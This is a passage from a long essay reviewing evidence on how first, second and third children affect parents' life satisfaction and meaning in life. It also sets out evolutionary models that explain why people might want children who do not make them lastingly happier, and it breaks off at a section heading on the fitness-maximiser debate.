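Parents decide whether to have a second child after finding out what the first one is like. Among the 2,016 German parents, those who went on to have another were 0.20 points above their starting level of satisfaction in the year of the first birth, compared with 0.12 for those not observed having a second. The following year they were 0.08 points below it, compared with 0.18 for the other group. They had also been more satisfied at the start. Studies of second births therefore describe people who responded relatively well to parenthood, and parents who stopped at one might have gained even less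 from another child. This selection also helps explain why people keep having children when the average gain is so small, since those who enjoy it least are more likely to stop.

Parents who choose to have another child may differ from those who don't, which makes it hard to isolate the child's effect on their happiness. Researchers can get around this by using the sex of the first two children, which is close to random. Parents with two boys or two girls are more likely to try for a third child than parents with one of each. If the first group turns out happier, and the only relevant difference between the groups is how many parents have a third child, the extra children must be responsible.

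Priebe (2020) used this method in developing countries. According to Huebener and Odermatt's summary, an ordinary comparison linked a third child to lower well-being, while the comparison based on the children's sex indicated that a third child raised it. Perhaps parents of three in these countries are less happy for other reasons, such as poverty, which the ordinary comparison doesn't separate from the effect of the child.

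However, the method may be biased, because a couple who longed for a daughter and had two sons may be disappointed whether or not they try again. *Children's Sex and the Happiness of Parents* tests the prediction that parents with two children of the same sex are less happy. If the prediction is right, the sex of the children affects happiness directly as well as through the third child, and the method mixes the two effects. This bias would make the effect of a third child on happiness look worse than it is, so it can't explain Priebe's positive result. The method also measures the effect only on parents who had a third child because of the sex of the first two, and they may have wanted that child more than most.

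Twin births also add a child by chance, since the parents may have planned only one. Myrskylä and Margolis tried both methods on their European data, but neither group was large enough to give a clear answer. The evidence on second and third children in Germany and Britain still comes mainly from following people who chose to have them.

### When a wanted child arrives

Fertility treatment allows a more direct comparison, because everyone who undergoes it has shown a strong wish for a child and only some succeed. Huebener and Odermatt studied 722 people in a German survey from 2021 and 2022 who had been through in-vitro fertilization (IVF). About a third of the women and just over a quarter of the men had no biological children.

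Fathers rated their life satisfaction 0.56 points higher than childless men did. Allowing for sampling error, the true difference is probably between 0.2 and 0.9. Mothers rated theirs 0.14 points higher than childless women did, which could be chance, since the true difference is probably between −0.2 and 0.5. The gap between these two differences is just as uncertain and could be close to zero.

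Mothers were more satisfied in the first year after the birth, but the difference then disappeared. The data make a lasting loss of more than about 0.3 points, or a lasting gain of more than about 0.35, unlikely. Fathers stayed more satisfied until their first child was about nine.

These women wanted a child enough to go through hormone treatment, repeated procedures and considerable expense, so having one carried great decision utility for them. Yet a few years later, those who had a child were about as satisfied with their lives as those who did not.

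Huebener and Odermatt suggest that the unfair division of work may be one reason why mothers' gain fades. Mothers worked about 12 fewer hours a week in paid jobs than childless women and took on more of the housework. They were 8 percentage points more likely to say that they did much more than their fair share of the work overall. They were also less satisfied with their relationship, by 0.6 points, and with the division of housework, by 0.5 points. Fathers' working hours and satisfaction with their relationship did not change significantly. If the division of work does contribute, the result partly reflects how German couples run their households.

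Success in IVF is not entirely random. Older women are less likely to succeed, and people who can afford more attempts, or who want a child more, may keep trying until one works. The survey did not record how many attempts people made. But Huebener and Odermatt found few differences in background between the people who had children and those who did not, and adjusting for age, education and other characteristics hardly changed the results.

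A bigger difficulty is that the childless people in this study had tried hard for a child and failed, which may have made them less satisfied than if they had never wanted one. Parents would then look better off by comparison. Some couples also abandon treatment because of stress or arguments, which could bias the comparison in the same direction. Both problems would exaggerate the benefit of having a child, so they could account for part of the fathers' gain. They also make it harder to believe that the study missed a large gain for mothers.

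The results were almost the same when Huebener and Odermatt left out parents with more than one child. This is a weak test of how further children affect satisfaction, but there was no sign that parents with larger families were more satisfied.

Studies using other methods have found somewhat better results for parents. According to Huebener and Odermatt's review, Baetschmann and colleagues (2016) matched German mothers with childless women who had been similar beforehand, including in how much they cared about having a family, and found a lasting gain in well-being for the mothers. Balbo and Arpino (2016) used a similar approach in Britain and found such a gain mainly for men. Two further studies used changes in family policy that led some people to have children when they otherwise would not have, and also found that children raised well-being. But more generous leave or benefits might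 please parents even if the children did not, so it is hard to separate the effect of having children from the effect of the policy.

### Mood and meaning

The studies so far mostly measure life satisfaction. A parent's mood could be worse than that rating suggests, and their sense of purpose could be greater.

*Is Parenthood Contributing to Emotional Wellbeing?* (2026) compared parents with non-parents among 5,556 people from 10 nations. Parents scored slightly higher on meaning in life, and the difference was larger for women. The two groups scored almost the same on life satisfaction and on every measure of pleasant and unpleasant feeling. The researchers had expected, on evolutionary grounds, that parents would do better. PsyPost's *New study suggests parenthood increases meaning in life* adds that parents seemed to have an emotional advantage until the researchers allowed for relationship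 status. Having a partner predicted daily happiness much better than having a child did.

The 2026 paper describes the same result in an earlier study of a representative American sample. Parents scored higher on happiness, life satisfaction and meaning, but after the researchers adjusted for relationship status, only a small difference in meaning remained. *Prevalence and characteristics of childfree adults in Michigan (USA)* reports a case in which a similar adjustment turned a positive link between parenthood and happiness into a negative one. A survey that ignores partners will often attribute to children the happiness of being in a couple. But if having a child sometimes breaks couples up or holds them together, adjusting for partners leaves out part of the child's effect.

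In the largest recent comparison of satisfaction and meaning, *Parenthood in Europe*, Hudde and Jacob (2025) analysed answers from more than 43,000 people in 30 European countries. Parents reported more meaning in life whatever their sex, social position or country. The results for life satisfaction depended on all three and tended to be worse for parents in difficult circumstances. The Institute for Family Studies' *Children Give Life Meaning Across All European Countries* reports that, with other characteristics held equal, mothers were less satisfied than women without children, and fathers were more satisfied than men without them.

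Hudde and Jacob counted people as parents if children lived in their household, so a woman of 60 whose three sons had left home would fall into the comparison group. Their study therefore can't show how having raised children affects people later on. Like the other surveys of this kind, it also can't rule out that people with a stronger sense of purpose are more likely to have children.

An average mood can also hide large swings. A mother who rates the hours of her day 9, 3, 9 and 3 has the same average as a childless neighbour who rates every hour 6. In NTU's *Think having children will make you happier?* (2026), the economist Nattavudh Powdthavee says that mothers have much more daily volatility in their emotional well-being than non-parents, and he thinks this contributes to their unremarkable life satisfaction.

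Some of the low points show up in other measures. Huebener and Odermatt cite Deaton and Stone (2014) and others for evidence that parents have more stress and anxiety, and other studies that found that they sleep less and have more conflict with their partners. Recent work on mental health and antidepressant prescriptions suggests that parenthood harms mental health, especially among mothers, and that the harm accumulates over time. Prescriptions are useful evidence because they don't depend on how people fill in a happiness scale, although they also reflect how readily people see a doctor.

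### What parents say about their children

People give much more positive answers when researchers ask them directly about children. *Is Parenthood Contributing to Emotional Wellbeing?* describes a study of Greek-speaking parents in which over 97% agreed that love and other positive emotions were an advantage of being a parent, and over 87% agreed that children gave life meaning. It also cites a review that found that people all over the world believe parents are happier.

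Parents may be right about the love that comes with having children but wrong about its effect on their lives as a whole. A father asked about the advantages of children will think of his daughter's laugh, but the question doesn't cover anything he gave up. A general question about his life may also bring to mind his job, his debts and his marriage.

Parents may be reluctant to say that having children hasn't made them happier. Kohler told Penn Today that there is a stigma to saying that a second or third child did not make you any happier. He suggested that without the stigma, people might have learned this from their friends. Questions about regret have the same problem, because a mother who says she regrets having a child seems to be saying that she doesn't love the child. General questions about life satisfaction are less affected by this stigma, since they don't mention children and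 a dissatisfied parent can blame something else. This is a good reason to trust them more than direct questions, at least about how children affect satisfaction.

Kohler, who was expecting his own second child at the time, also suggested that couples have a second child for reasons besides their own well-being, such as providing a companion for the first. A couple with this aim could be content with their decision even if they had correctly predicted that it would make them no happier.

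### Age, country and money

The effect of a first birth on satisfaction varies greatly with the parent's age. In the German and British panels, people who became parents between 18 and 22 were no more satisfied than before even in the year of the birth, and their satisfaction mostly declined. Those who were 23 to 34 had the usual rise and fall. Those who were 35 or older stayed at or above their starting level for years afterwards, although the evidence for a lasting gain was weaker in Britain than in Germany. Men gained more from a first child if they had at least 12 years of schooling, but education made no difference for women.

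Waiting is not necessarily good advice, because these figures leave out people who postponed having children and then found that they couldn't have any. Myrskylä and Margolis also had no information about miscarriages or stillbirths, which are more common among older women. These losses could have lowered satisfaction in the years before a successful birth and so made the later gain look bigger.

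A parent's present age also matters. Margolis and Myrskylä (2010), in *A global perspective on happiness and fertility*, examined surveys from 86 countries and found that people with more children were less happy on the whole. This link weakened with age and became positive after 40. The Max Planck Institute for Demographic Research (2011) described the results in more detail:

- Parents under 30 were less happy with each additional child.
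- Parents aged 30 to 39 were as happy as childless people of their age, unless they had four or more children.
- Parents over 40 were happier than childless people, unless they had more than three.
- Parents over 50 were generally happier, however many children they had.

"Children may be a long-term investment in happiness," Myrskylä said. But the surveys compare different people at different ages rather than following the same people from 25 to 55, and today's older parents had their children in another era. Kohler and colleagues found no benefit among Danish twins aged 50 to 70. A German project, described in Humboldt University of Berlin's *Long-term psychological study*, followed parents and childless people for nearly 25 years on average and compared only those who had been similar before the first birth. The two groups were about equally satisfied for almost all of their lives.

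One explanation is that parents depend on their grown children more in some countries than in others. Margolis and Myrskylä found the strongest positive link between having children and happiness among the people most likely to benefit from their children's support. A widow without a pension may depend on her sons for food and a home, whereas a Danish widow can rely on state support. The global average could then be positive for older parents even if having children made Danish and German parents no happier.

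Grandchildren could also explain part of the advantage in later life. Many parents over 50 are grandparents, but the global comparison grouped people by how many children they had, so it can't separate the pleasure of grandchildren from the relief of having children who have left home. The Danish comparison can't either, but it loosely limits how large the benefit of grandchildren could be. If grandchildren greatly increased satisfaction, twins with children should have been noticeably more satisfied by age 70, unless something else about having children cancelled the gain.

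The Nordic countries stand out within Europe. Hudde and Jacob found that parents there were more satisfied with their lives than people without children and had a greater sense of meaning. They point to Nordic culture and family policy, though comparing countries can't show which policies matter, or whether any do. A review of research on single parents, described by PsyPost, found that parents' well-being was higher where full-day childcare had expanded, and that single mothers were happier in countries with more equality between the sexes.

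The difference between British and German parents also fits this pattern. British parents who had a partner when their first child was born became more satisfied over the years, while those without a partner did not. In Germany, the two groups differed little. Myrskylä and Margolis note that 40% to 46% of lone mothers in Britain were poor, compared with 27% to 30% in Germany. They suggest that tax and family policies and different attitudes to single parents may have contributed.

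Money could explain much of the disappointment. Sutherland's *How Children Affect Parents' Life Satisfaction* summarizes research by the sociologist Matthias Pollmann-Schult, who argued from German panel data that becoming a parent would raise life satisfaction if children did not take so much time and money. Huebener and Odermatt cite Blanchflower and Clark (2021) among the studies that connect children with financial strain.

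This seems to conflict with Myrskylä and Margolis's finding that the path of satisfaction around a first birth hardly changed when they controlled for changes in income, health, work and marriage. But household income doesn't account for a family's expenses. A couple who earn €40,000 both before and after a birth have less money for themselves afterwards. Both findings can be true if the cost of a child matters more than any fall in earnings.

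### How large the changes are

Most of these effects are small compared with those of other life events. Some of the comparisons come from the German panel, which used the same 0 to 10 scale for everyone, and others come from the Max Planck Institute's press release. The figures for income and health are differences between people, while those for first and second births are changes in the same people over time.

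| Event or difference | Life satisfaction, in points |
|---|---|
| First child, first interview after the birth | +0.32 |
| First child, 1–2 years later | +0.05 (could be zero) |
| Second child, around the birth | about +0.16 |
| Third child, around the birth | no gain |
| A child after IVF, fathers | +0.56 |
| A child after IVF, mothers | +0.14 (could be zero) |
| Twice the household income | +0.05 |
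| Poor instead of very good health | −1.16 |
| Divorce | −0.6 |
| Unemployment or death of a partner | −1.0 |

A first child raises German parents' reported happiness by more than doubling their income would be expected to, but the rise is mostly gone within two years. The clearest exception is the fathers in the IVF study, whose gain is about half as large as the loss from becoming unemployed. For mothers, the best European evidence points to a brief rise followed by little or no change, while Chinese mothers fare worse. Meaning in life is the only outcome that was higher for parents in every setting Hudde and Jacob examined, but surveys of this kind can't prove that the children were the cause.

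In the Swedish registers, a third child added about as much to people's estimated fitness as the first. If satisfaction followed fitness, a third birth would raise parents' satisfaction about as much as a first, but the German parents showed no gain from a third.

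## How selection could favour children who do not make parents happier

The argument from parents' reported happiness to the falsity of the fitness model runs as follows:

1. According to the fitness model, the evolved goal of human behaviour is to leave descendants.
2. A further child usually brings parents closer to that goal.
3. Happiness measures how well people are doing by their evolved goal.
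4. If the model is true, a further child should therefore usually make parents happier.
5. Second and third children often don't make parents happier, so the model is false.

The Swedish registers support the second step, at least for modern conditions. The evidence for the fifth step is weaker, especially for third births. But the argument depends most on the third step, which is a claim about psychology and not part of the fitness model.

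The evolutionary psychologists Kenrick and Krems (2018) write in *Well-Being, Self-Actualization, and Fundamental Motives* that feelings of well-being should be "systematically calibrated to one's fitness". But they doubt that the brain has a single gauge of fitness, and propose separate ones for safety, friendship, status, finding a partner, keeping a partner and caring for family. In their example, a hedge fund star who spent his twenties getting rich may regret, in his early thirties, that he has no wife or children. An overall rating of life has to combine these gauges somehow. A third child could be a success on the gauge for family care while leaving the parents with less status and less time together.

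Even if happiness is a single gauge of reproductive success, it might show current progress rather than the total, as a speedometer shows a car's speed rather than the distance it has travelled. Parents of four should be happier than parents of two if happiness tracks the total, but the number of children they already have makes no difference if it tracks current progress. Kenrick and Krems's examples suggest that it tracks progress. In one, an ancestor who had just caught several fish did better to notice the leak in his roof than to sit back content. They also cite a 1999 study by Oishi and colleagues, who found that people feel better on days when they make progress towards goals they value.

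Burnham and Phelan (2023) argue in *Biological welfare economics* that selection shaped all human emotions solely to change behaviour in ways that raise relative reproductive success. If so, good and bad choices need to feel different, but a person's feelings need not reflect how many good choices they have made.

### Happiness as a signal with a limited range

In *Evolutionary Efficiency and Happiness* (2007; draft 2005), Rayo and Becker turn this idea into a mathematical model. A forager sees where the fruit trees and dangers are, and chooses a path by comparing the average happiness she expects from each. She brings home an amount of fruit y, which depends partly on luck, and then feels happiness V(y). Fruit stands for anything that used to help people reproduce, including health, sex, wealth and the welfare of family.

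The shape of V matters because of two limits. A brain can produce only so much pleasure or distress, so the model restricts happiness to a range from 0 to 1. The forager also can't tell two paths apart if their expected happiness differs by less than some small amount, so she chooses between them at random.

Either limit alone would be harmless. If her happiness were unlimited, each extra kilogram of fruit could add enough happiness for her to notice, and if her sensitivity were perfect, she would notice even a tiny increase. With both limits, happiness that rises steeply over one range of harvests has to be nearly flat over the rest. The steep part is most useful where it separates the best choice from choices that are almost as good.

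Let f(y | best) be the probability density of each harvest if she takes the best path, and f(y | worse) the density if she takes a slightly worse one. The difference in expected happiness between the paths is

∫ V(y) [f(y | best) − f(y | worse)] dy

This is largest if V is 1 wherever the first density is higher and 0 wherever the second is higher. In the model, each density has a single peak at its average, so the two curves cross once, between the averages. As the forager's sensitivity improves, the worse paths she might still confuse with the best one become nearly as good as the best, and the crossing point approaches the average harvest from the best path. Rayo and Becker's result in this limit is

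V(y) = 1 if y is at least E[y | best], and 0 otherwise

She is happy if she does at least as well as someone making the best choice could expect, and unhappy if she does worse.

Suppose the better path yields 10 kg on average and the worse one 9 kg, and both yields are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2 kg. In a rich season, the averages are 30 kg and 29 kg. The table gives the difference in expected happiness between the two paths.

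| How happiness depends on the harvest | Lean season | Rich season |
|---|---|---|
| Rises evenly from 0 at 0 kg to 1 at 100 kg | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Jumps from 0 to 1 at 10 kg | 0.19 | 0.00 |
| Jumps from 0 to 1 at 30 kg | 0.00 | 0.19 |

If she can't detect differences below 0.05, the even scale never helps her choose. A jump at 10 kg works well in the lean season but is useless in the rich one, when both paths almost always bring more than that, so the jump has to move with the season. When it does, her average happiness on the better path is 0.5 in both seasons, although she brings home three times as much fruit in the rich one.

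Real feelings don't switch between bliss and misery at a single point. Rayo and Becker obtain a smoother, S-shaped curve if moving far from a normal level of happiness strains the body. They also expect a more gradual rise if the person knows things about her situation that the scale can't include. In both cases, happiness still changes fastest around a benchmark.

### Habituation and comparison with neighbours

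In the model, the benchmark is the best available prediction of what a person could achieve. Yesterday's result often helps with this prediction. If changes in the forager's luck or skill are permanent, her last harvest is the best guide to the next one, so the benchmark for period t is

benchmark = yₜ₋₁

She is then happy only if she does better than last time. If her fortune this season depends on several past seasons, the benchmark also includes earlier harvests, and she can get used to a gain more gradually, a process called habituation.

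Other people's results are informative too. When everyone finds little fruit, the cause is probably the weather, so a small harvest isn't evidence of a bad choice. If each person's own luck is temporary, the best benchmark is the average harvest of the group. Combining shared shocks with permanent changes in individual fortune gives

benchmark = yₜ₋₁ + (average harvest now − average harvest last time)

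Suppose a woman collected 10 kg last season while the average rose from 8 kg to 11 kg. Her benchmark is now 13 kg, so 12 kg will disappoint her, even though it is more than she collected last season and more than most people have. But if the average then stays at 11 kg, her next benchmark will be the 12 kg she has just collected. She gets used to her neighbours' success as well as her own. A neighbour who has always been richer should therefore bother her less than one who has recently overtaken her.

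In all of Rayo and Becker's examples, a person who keeps making the best choices has the same average happiness in every period, whatever she has already gained. Only new luck moves her above or below that average. If the same holds for parents, good news such as finding a partner or conceiving should make people happier for a while, until the benchmark rises to match. The brief rise in satisfaction around first births in Germany and Britain roughly fits this pattern.

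The model fits later births less well. If a third child advances a person's evolved goal, satisfaction should rise for a time, but in Germany it did not. A moving benchmark also cannot by itself explain why Danish women with several children rated their lives lower than mothers of one did, because habituation should return them to where they started, not below it.

### Why a choice can feel better in prospect than in result

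Habituation also raises the question of why a couple would want a third child if they knew it would not make them happier for long. *The evolution of decision and experienced utilities* (Robson and Samuelson, 2011) offers an answer based on the same two limits. Its leading example comes from a 1998 study by Schkade and Kahneman, in which people expected to be much happier in California, mainly because of the weather, but Californians were no happier than anyone else.

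In Robson and Samuelson's model, a person makes one choice now and another later. The first produces some fitness, z₁, which depends partly on luck. A share γ of this carries over to the second period, as when a well-fed child grows into a healthy adult. The second choice then adds more. One utility function guides the first choice, and another applies once its result is known. Both jump from 0 to 1 when total fitness passes a bar, but the bars differ:

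- When deciding: (1 + γ)f₁ + f₂
- Afterwards: (1 + γ)z₁ + f₂

Here f₁ is the fitness a person could expect from the best first choice, and f₂ is what she could expect to add in the second period if she had chosen well. The only difference is that the actual result, z₁, replaces f₁. After the first period, the bar includes that result, and the full range of happiness can guide the next choice.

To apply this, suppose a couple with two children is deciding whether to have a third. They can expect five grandchildren with two children and seven with three. Luck has a standard deviation of two grandchildren, and the extra child counts as part of the first period's result. Robson and Samuelson don't count grandchildren, and leave open how to weigh them against children.

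| | Two children | Three children |
|---|---|---|
| Expected grandchildren | 5 | 7 |
| Bar when deciding | 7 | 7 |
| Chance of reaching it | 16% | 50% |
| Bar afterwards | 5 | 7 |
| Chance of reaching it | 50% | 50% |

When the couple decide, having a third child is far more attractive than stopping at two. A survey a few years later would find no difference in average happiness between families with two children and families with three. The third child has high decision utility but adds nothing to experienced utility, although it has raised the couple's fitness by exactly as much as the model assumed.

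If the couple foresee that the bar will move, they expect a 50% chance of happiness with either family size, so happiness gives them no reason to have the third child. In Robson and Samuelson's model, selection therefore favours people who don't anticipate the change. They care about the first choice because they don't expect the bar to move, and when it does move, they have a reason to care about the second choice too.

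Foresight can also push people towards bad choices. In one of Robson and Samuelson's examples, a person chooses an investment x between 0 and 1. It lowers her fitness by x² in the first period and raises it by an expected 2x in the second. If the first-period loss carries over in full (γ = 1), total expected fitness is 2x − 2x². Someone who doesn't foresee the change in her feelings picks x = 1/2 and gains 0.5. Someone who foresees it knows that the standard she later judges outcomes by will fall to offset the early loss, so she ignores that loss, picks x = 1 and gains nothing. Robson and Samuelson call such a person "hyperpatient".

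Rayo and Becker describe a case in which foresight does no harm. If the benchmark depends on what a person could have achieved rather than what she did achieve, she can't lower it by making less effort, so she has no reason to hold back even if she knows exactly how it works. The ignorance that Robson and Samuelson's model requires is therefore not necessary in every model where happiness adapts.

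There is some evidence for this kind of ignorance. Rayo and Becker cite studies from the late 1990s in which people underestimated how much they would adapt to new circumstances. Ignorance is harder to assume in parents, though, because a couple considering a third child have already felt their happiness rise and fall twice. German parents who had responded well to a first child were also more likely to have a second, which suggests that people learn something from how earlier children made them feel. Robson and Samuelson suggest that a richer model could include people who foresee only part of the change.

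### Wanting and liking

These models separate how strongly an option attracts people from how much pleasure it brings, and brain experiments suggest that the two can be separate. *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (Robinson and Berridge, 2024) reviews research on dopamine, a chemical that carries signals between brain cells. Researchers once thought that dopamine produced pleasure. To test this, Berridge and others used rats' facial expressions to measure how much they enjoyed sweet tastes. Rats lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones, much as human infants do.

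Rats that had lost 98–99% of the dopamine in the relevant parts of the brain never ate, drank or sought any other reward of their own accord. But when researchers put a sweet solution in their mouths, they showed the normal signs of enjoyment. Stimulating the dopamine system made rats work harder for food, but they seemed to enjoy it no more than before. Drugs that suppress dopamine reduce how much people say they want rewards but not how much they like them. Patients with Parkinson's disease, which depletes dopamine, still gave normal ratings to sugar and milkshakes, even when they were apathetic about such rewards.

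Robinson and Berridge use the separation to explain addiction. Repeated use of a drug can make some people's dopamine systems more reactive, so they want the drug more and more, even though they enjoy it the same amount or less. In one study, cocaine users kept choosing a button that gave a very low dose over one that gave salt water, although they said both were worthless.

A paper on heroin and cocaine, *Opposite environmental gating of the experienced utility ('liking') and decision utility ('wanting')*, links liking to experienced utility and wanting to decision utility. But liking in the rat experiments is the immediate pleasure of a taste, whereas life satisfaction is a considered judgement. Wanting, in this research, is often a sudden urge set off by a cue. The smell of a newborn might set off a similar urge, but couples usually discuss having a third child for months.

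The experiment closest to parenthood measured responses to pictures of babies. In *The Motivational Salience of Infant Faces Is Similar for Men and Women*, Parsons, Young and colleagues (2011) asked 71 people aged 17 to 24, none of them parents, to rate the attractiveness of baby and adult faces. In a separate task, each picture stayed on the screen for five seconds unless the participant pressed keys to extend or shorten that time. Women rated the babies as more attractive than men did, but the two sexes did about the same amount of work to see them. This mismatch between ratings and effort could reflect a real difference between liking and wanting, or women may have felt less free to give a baby a low rating. Parsons and colleagues say that any link to the care people give their own children is still speculative.

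Some neuroscientists don't accept so sharp a division. *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* sets out Rolls's theory that when genes specify a reward, the same specification makes an animal work for it and produces the emotion when the animal gets it. An advantage of this arrangement is that genes would not have to specify each goal twice. But separate systems for wanting and pleasure could start from the same goal and still respond differently to experience, as the addiction research suggests. The brain evidence shows that people could strongly want a child without a matching gain in pleasure from having one, but it doesn't show that this happens.

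### Rival explanations

Parents' reports could also fit the fitness model without a moving benchmark, if another child would lower their expected number of grandchildren. For example, if a third child endangered the first two, selection could have favoured parents who felt worse after having a third.

Parents may also **lack the help with childcare** that ancestral parents had. *Simulating the Evolution of the Human Family* reports that mothers in every culture have help raising children. It cites Hill and Hurtado's finding that couples in the South American foraging societies they studied could not get enough food for themselves and their children without help. *Girls in early childhood increase food returns of nursing women*, a study of the BaYaka in the Republic of Congo, cites evidence that help with childcare raises mothers' fertility and improves children's health and survival. It also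 says that a nursing mother without help must either spend less time looking for food or put her baby at risk by leaving it in camp or taking it along.

Biologists disagree about whether to call humans "cooperative breeders", a term they also use for some birds and mammals. *Hunter–Gatherer children's close-proximity networks* describes this as a dispute about the label, and treats extensive help with childcare as well established. If parents' feelings evolved in groups where others gave this much help, a couple alone in a flat with a toddler and a baby could be in a situation that hardly any of their ancestors faced.

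**New demands on parents' money and time** would have a similar effect. Foragers had to feed their children, but they did not pay for housing and years of schooling or leave a job to look after them. Children would be as rewarding as ever, but parents would give up more to raise them.

Finally, **the fitness model may be wrong**. People might want one or two children for company, or because their neighbours have them, and not want any more descendants.

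Each explanation leads to different expectations.

| Explanation | Birth order | Timing | Support | Wish for another child |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving benchmark | A similar rise and fall after each birth | A gain around the birth that soon fades | No lasting effect on happiness | Strong, with too much happiness expected |
| Too many for fitness | Gains up to the optimum, then losses | Losses begin when resources run short | More help raises the best number | Disappears at the optimum |
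| Lost childcare | Worse with several small children at once | Worst in the early years, then recovery | Help from relatives removes much of the loss | Stronger where relatives help |
| New costs | Each child strains the same budget | Losses last as long as the expense | Money and paid childcare help most | Remains, but people say they can't afford it |
| Fitness model wrong | Depends on the family size people want | Depends on what people want instead | Matters only if it serves other wants | Stops at the preferred size, even with ample means |

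In Germany, the rise in satisfaction was about half as large for a second birth as for a first, and absent for a third. This is evidence against a moving benchmark as the whole explanation. A third baby may be less of a surprise, but that should reduce the later disappointment as well as the rise in anticipation of the birth.

The same evidence supports the idea of a fitness optimum less well than it first appears to. In Sweden, a third child added about as much to estimated fitness as the first, and women in traditional farming and foraging societies commonly had many more than three children. It is hard to see why people who evolved in such conditions would feel that a third child was too many. A better version of this explanation concerns spacing. Short gaps between births were dangerous for children in some foraging groups, so parents might feel worse about a baby born soon after the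 last one, whatever its birth order. Comparing third births after short and long gaps would test this.

For first births, the timing of changes in satisfaction fits the idea that parents judge their lives against a moving benchmark. It fits a loss of help with childcare poorly, because German and British parents were most satisfied around the birth, when a baby needs constant attention. Excitement about the new baby could hide some of the strain. But German parents' satisfaction drifted down for several years after third births, and Chinese mothers' satisfaction had not recovered ten years after they had their first child. The continuing burdens of raising children could explain both patterns better than the demands of a newborn, although the German trend may be due to chance.

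Evidence on family support is more direct but incomplete. *The Generational Gift* estimates that care by grandparents raised mothers' satisfaction with their education or career by 7% relative to the average, with childcare by 9%, and with leisure by 11%. It found no statistically significant effect on overall life satisfaction, but its estimates were too imprecise to rule one out. The gains in leisure and work are what we would expect if lack of time is a large part of the problem. These gains don't show that grandparents help because they replace something ancestral mothers had, since paid childcare might have the same effect.

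*Lonely, stressed-out moms* makes the stronger claim that the loss of social support could largely explain the current crisis in mothers' mental health. This hypothesis concerns depression and other mood disorders around birth, so even if it is correct, it may explain little about how a mother rates her life when her children are eight and ten.

Results from parents who had used IVF suggest that the work involved in having a child affects parents' happiness at least as much as the child does. Fathers' gain in happiness lasted for years, while the gain for mothers, who took on more of the housework, soon faded. If children failed to make people happy, fathers should have gained as little as mothers. However, the difference between the two gains was too uncertain to settle the question.

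Measuring how much parents want another child would be the best way to tell whether they want children who won't make them happier or don't want more children at all. British mothers with one young child were more likely to have a second if relatives helped more, which fits the childcare explanation. But the number of births is a poor measure of how much people want children. A couple who stop at two may long for a third that they can't afford, or they may not want one. If they don't want one, that would be a problem for anyone who uses the fitness model to predict behaviour today, even if both children had made the couple very happy.

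Several explanations together fit the evidence best. Habituation probably accounts for much of the rise and fall in happiness around a first birth, while the time and money that children take help to explain why mothers fare worse than fathers and why later children bring smaller gains. Lost childcare plausibly adds to the time parents must spend, but researchers have not yet separated its effect from that of the demands of modern jobs. The happiness data are little reason to reject the fitness model, because every other explanation in the table is compatible with at least the historical reading.

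### Could these theories explain any result?

This compatibility is also a weakness, because a defender of the fitness model with enough freedom to choose among explanations never has to give up any part of it. If parents are happier than other people, the defender can say that happiness rewards reproduction. If they are no happier, the explanation can be that they now judge their happiness by a different standard, and if they are less happy, that modern parents have lost the help of relatives.

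Theories of depression after childbirth show how this can happen. According to *Postpartum Depression*, evolutionary psychiatrists see the condition as a strategy that helped a mother save her strength and signalled to relatives that she temporarily could not cooperate, so other women in the group could care for the baby. The review also describes a mismatch between this evolved response and current lifestyles. Both claims could be true if the signal once brought help but now reaches nobody who can give it. But together they allow low mood to count as evidence of a working adaptation in one place and of a mismatch in another. The theory is testable only if it specifies in advance which mothers should become depressed and whether help from relatives should shorten the illness.

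Rayo and Becker's model is easier to test than this. It predicts that expected changes should affect happiness less than surprises of the same size, and that a friend's recent success should hurt more than an advantage the friend has long had. A permanent gain in happiness from a fully expected change would count against the model. Fathers' satisfaction after IVF lasted about nine years, which suggests that any habituation can be slow. Since the model allows a benchmark that includes many past periods, its defenders would need to establish the speed of habituation from other evidence before using the model to explain parents' happiness.

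Robson and Samuelson's account would be hard to defend if people accurately predicted how a third child would affect their happiness, expected no gain, and still wanted the child as much as before. Their model also implies that people trained to give more weight to how they will feel later should appear more patient, accepting early hardship and refusing early pleasures that lead to later hardship. They did not build in this implication to fit known facts. Researchers could test it by training a random half of a group of couples, then comparing the two halves' plans and births over several years. After the training, couples who see children mainly as hard work with later rewards should want more of them, and couples who expect early joy followed by years of expense should want fewer.

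On the as-if reading, people evolved to behave as though they wanted descendants. This is a claim about choices in ancestral conditions, so no result about happiness alone could refute it. But defenders who dismiss the lack of a gain in happiness after a third birth for this reason can't then count the joy that follows the first as evidence for their view.

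## The dispute over whether humans are fitness maximisers

The worry that a defender of the fitness model can explain away any result also comes up repeatedly in a long online argument about whether people maximize fitness at all. The argument began in 2007 with *Adaptation-Executers, Not Fitness-Maximizers*, an essay by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky that uses Tooby and Cosmides' phrase.

Yudkowsky compares taste buds with a screwdriver. A designer makes a screwdriver to turn screws, but that purpose exists only in the designer's mind, and the tool won't reshape itself to fit a different screw. Similarly, people inherited a taste for sugar in the form of a sensor on the tongue, connected to circuits that make them want more of the same food. Neither the sensor nor the circuits detect whether eating leads to children.

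### Why organisms act and how they act

Tim Tyler thought this contrast was false. His comparison with Deep Blue was meant to show that organisms maximize their expected fitness by executing adaptations. A critic answered that a chess program calculates the value of its position, whereas animals think about food, mates and safety and never about fitness. Tyler replied that an organism counts as a fitness maximizer, whatever its inner workings, if it responds to what it senses in roughly the way a fitness maximizer would.

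Tyler extended the as-if reading to every environment. Robin Hanson claims only that people's behaviour resembled a fitness maximiser's in the environments where selection took place. Tyler argued that an organism in a strange environment is still maximising its expected fitness, even if its expectations no longer match the world.

Tyler's critics objected that any behaviour can be described as maximising expected fitness. Even a teenager who kills herself before having children could be said to do so, but with bad information. If the claim is instead that people explicitly try to spread their genes, they said, it is plainly false. Tyler answered that people certainly act as though they care about fitness, and gave as examples how a man reacts when someone kicks him in the testicles or threatens his son. A critic replied that the kick hurts, and that once we know this, knowing why the pain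 evolved doesn't help us further predict how the man will react.

Tyler's examples can't settle the dispute, because both sides predict the same reaction. A vasectomy would be a better test, since it hurts much less than a kick but ends a man's fertility. If men acted to maximize their fitness, they should resist it more fiercely than the kick. Yet many men who have all the children they want choose to have one, which is consistent with acting on ordinary wants.

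Thinking about fitness is more useful when we don't yet know what humans want. A biologist who had never met a human could use it to guess that people would love their children and fear snakes. Someone who already knows this can predict behaviour better from that love and fear than from fitness.

### How Tyler explained people with few children

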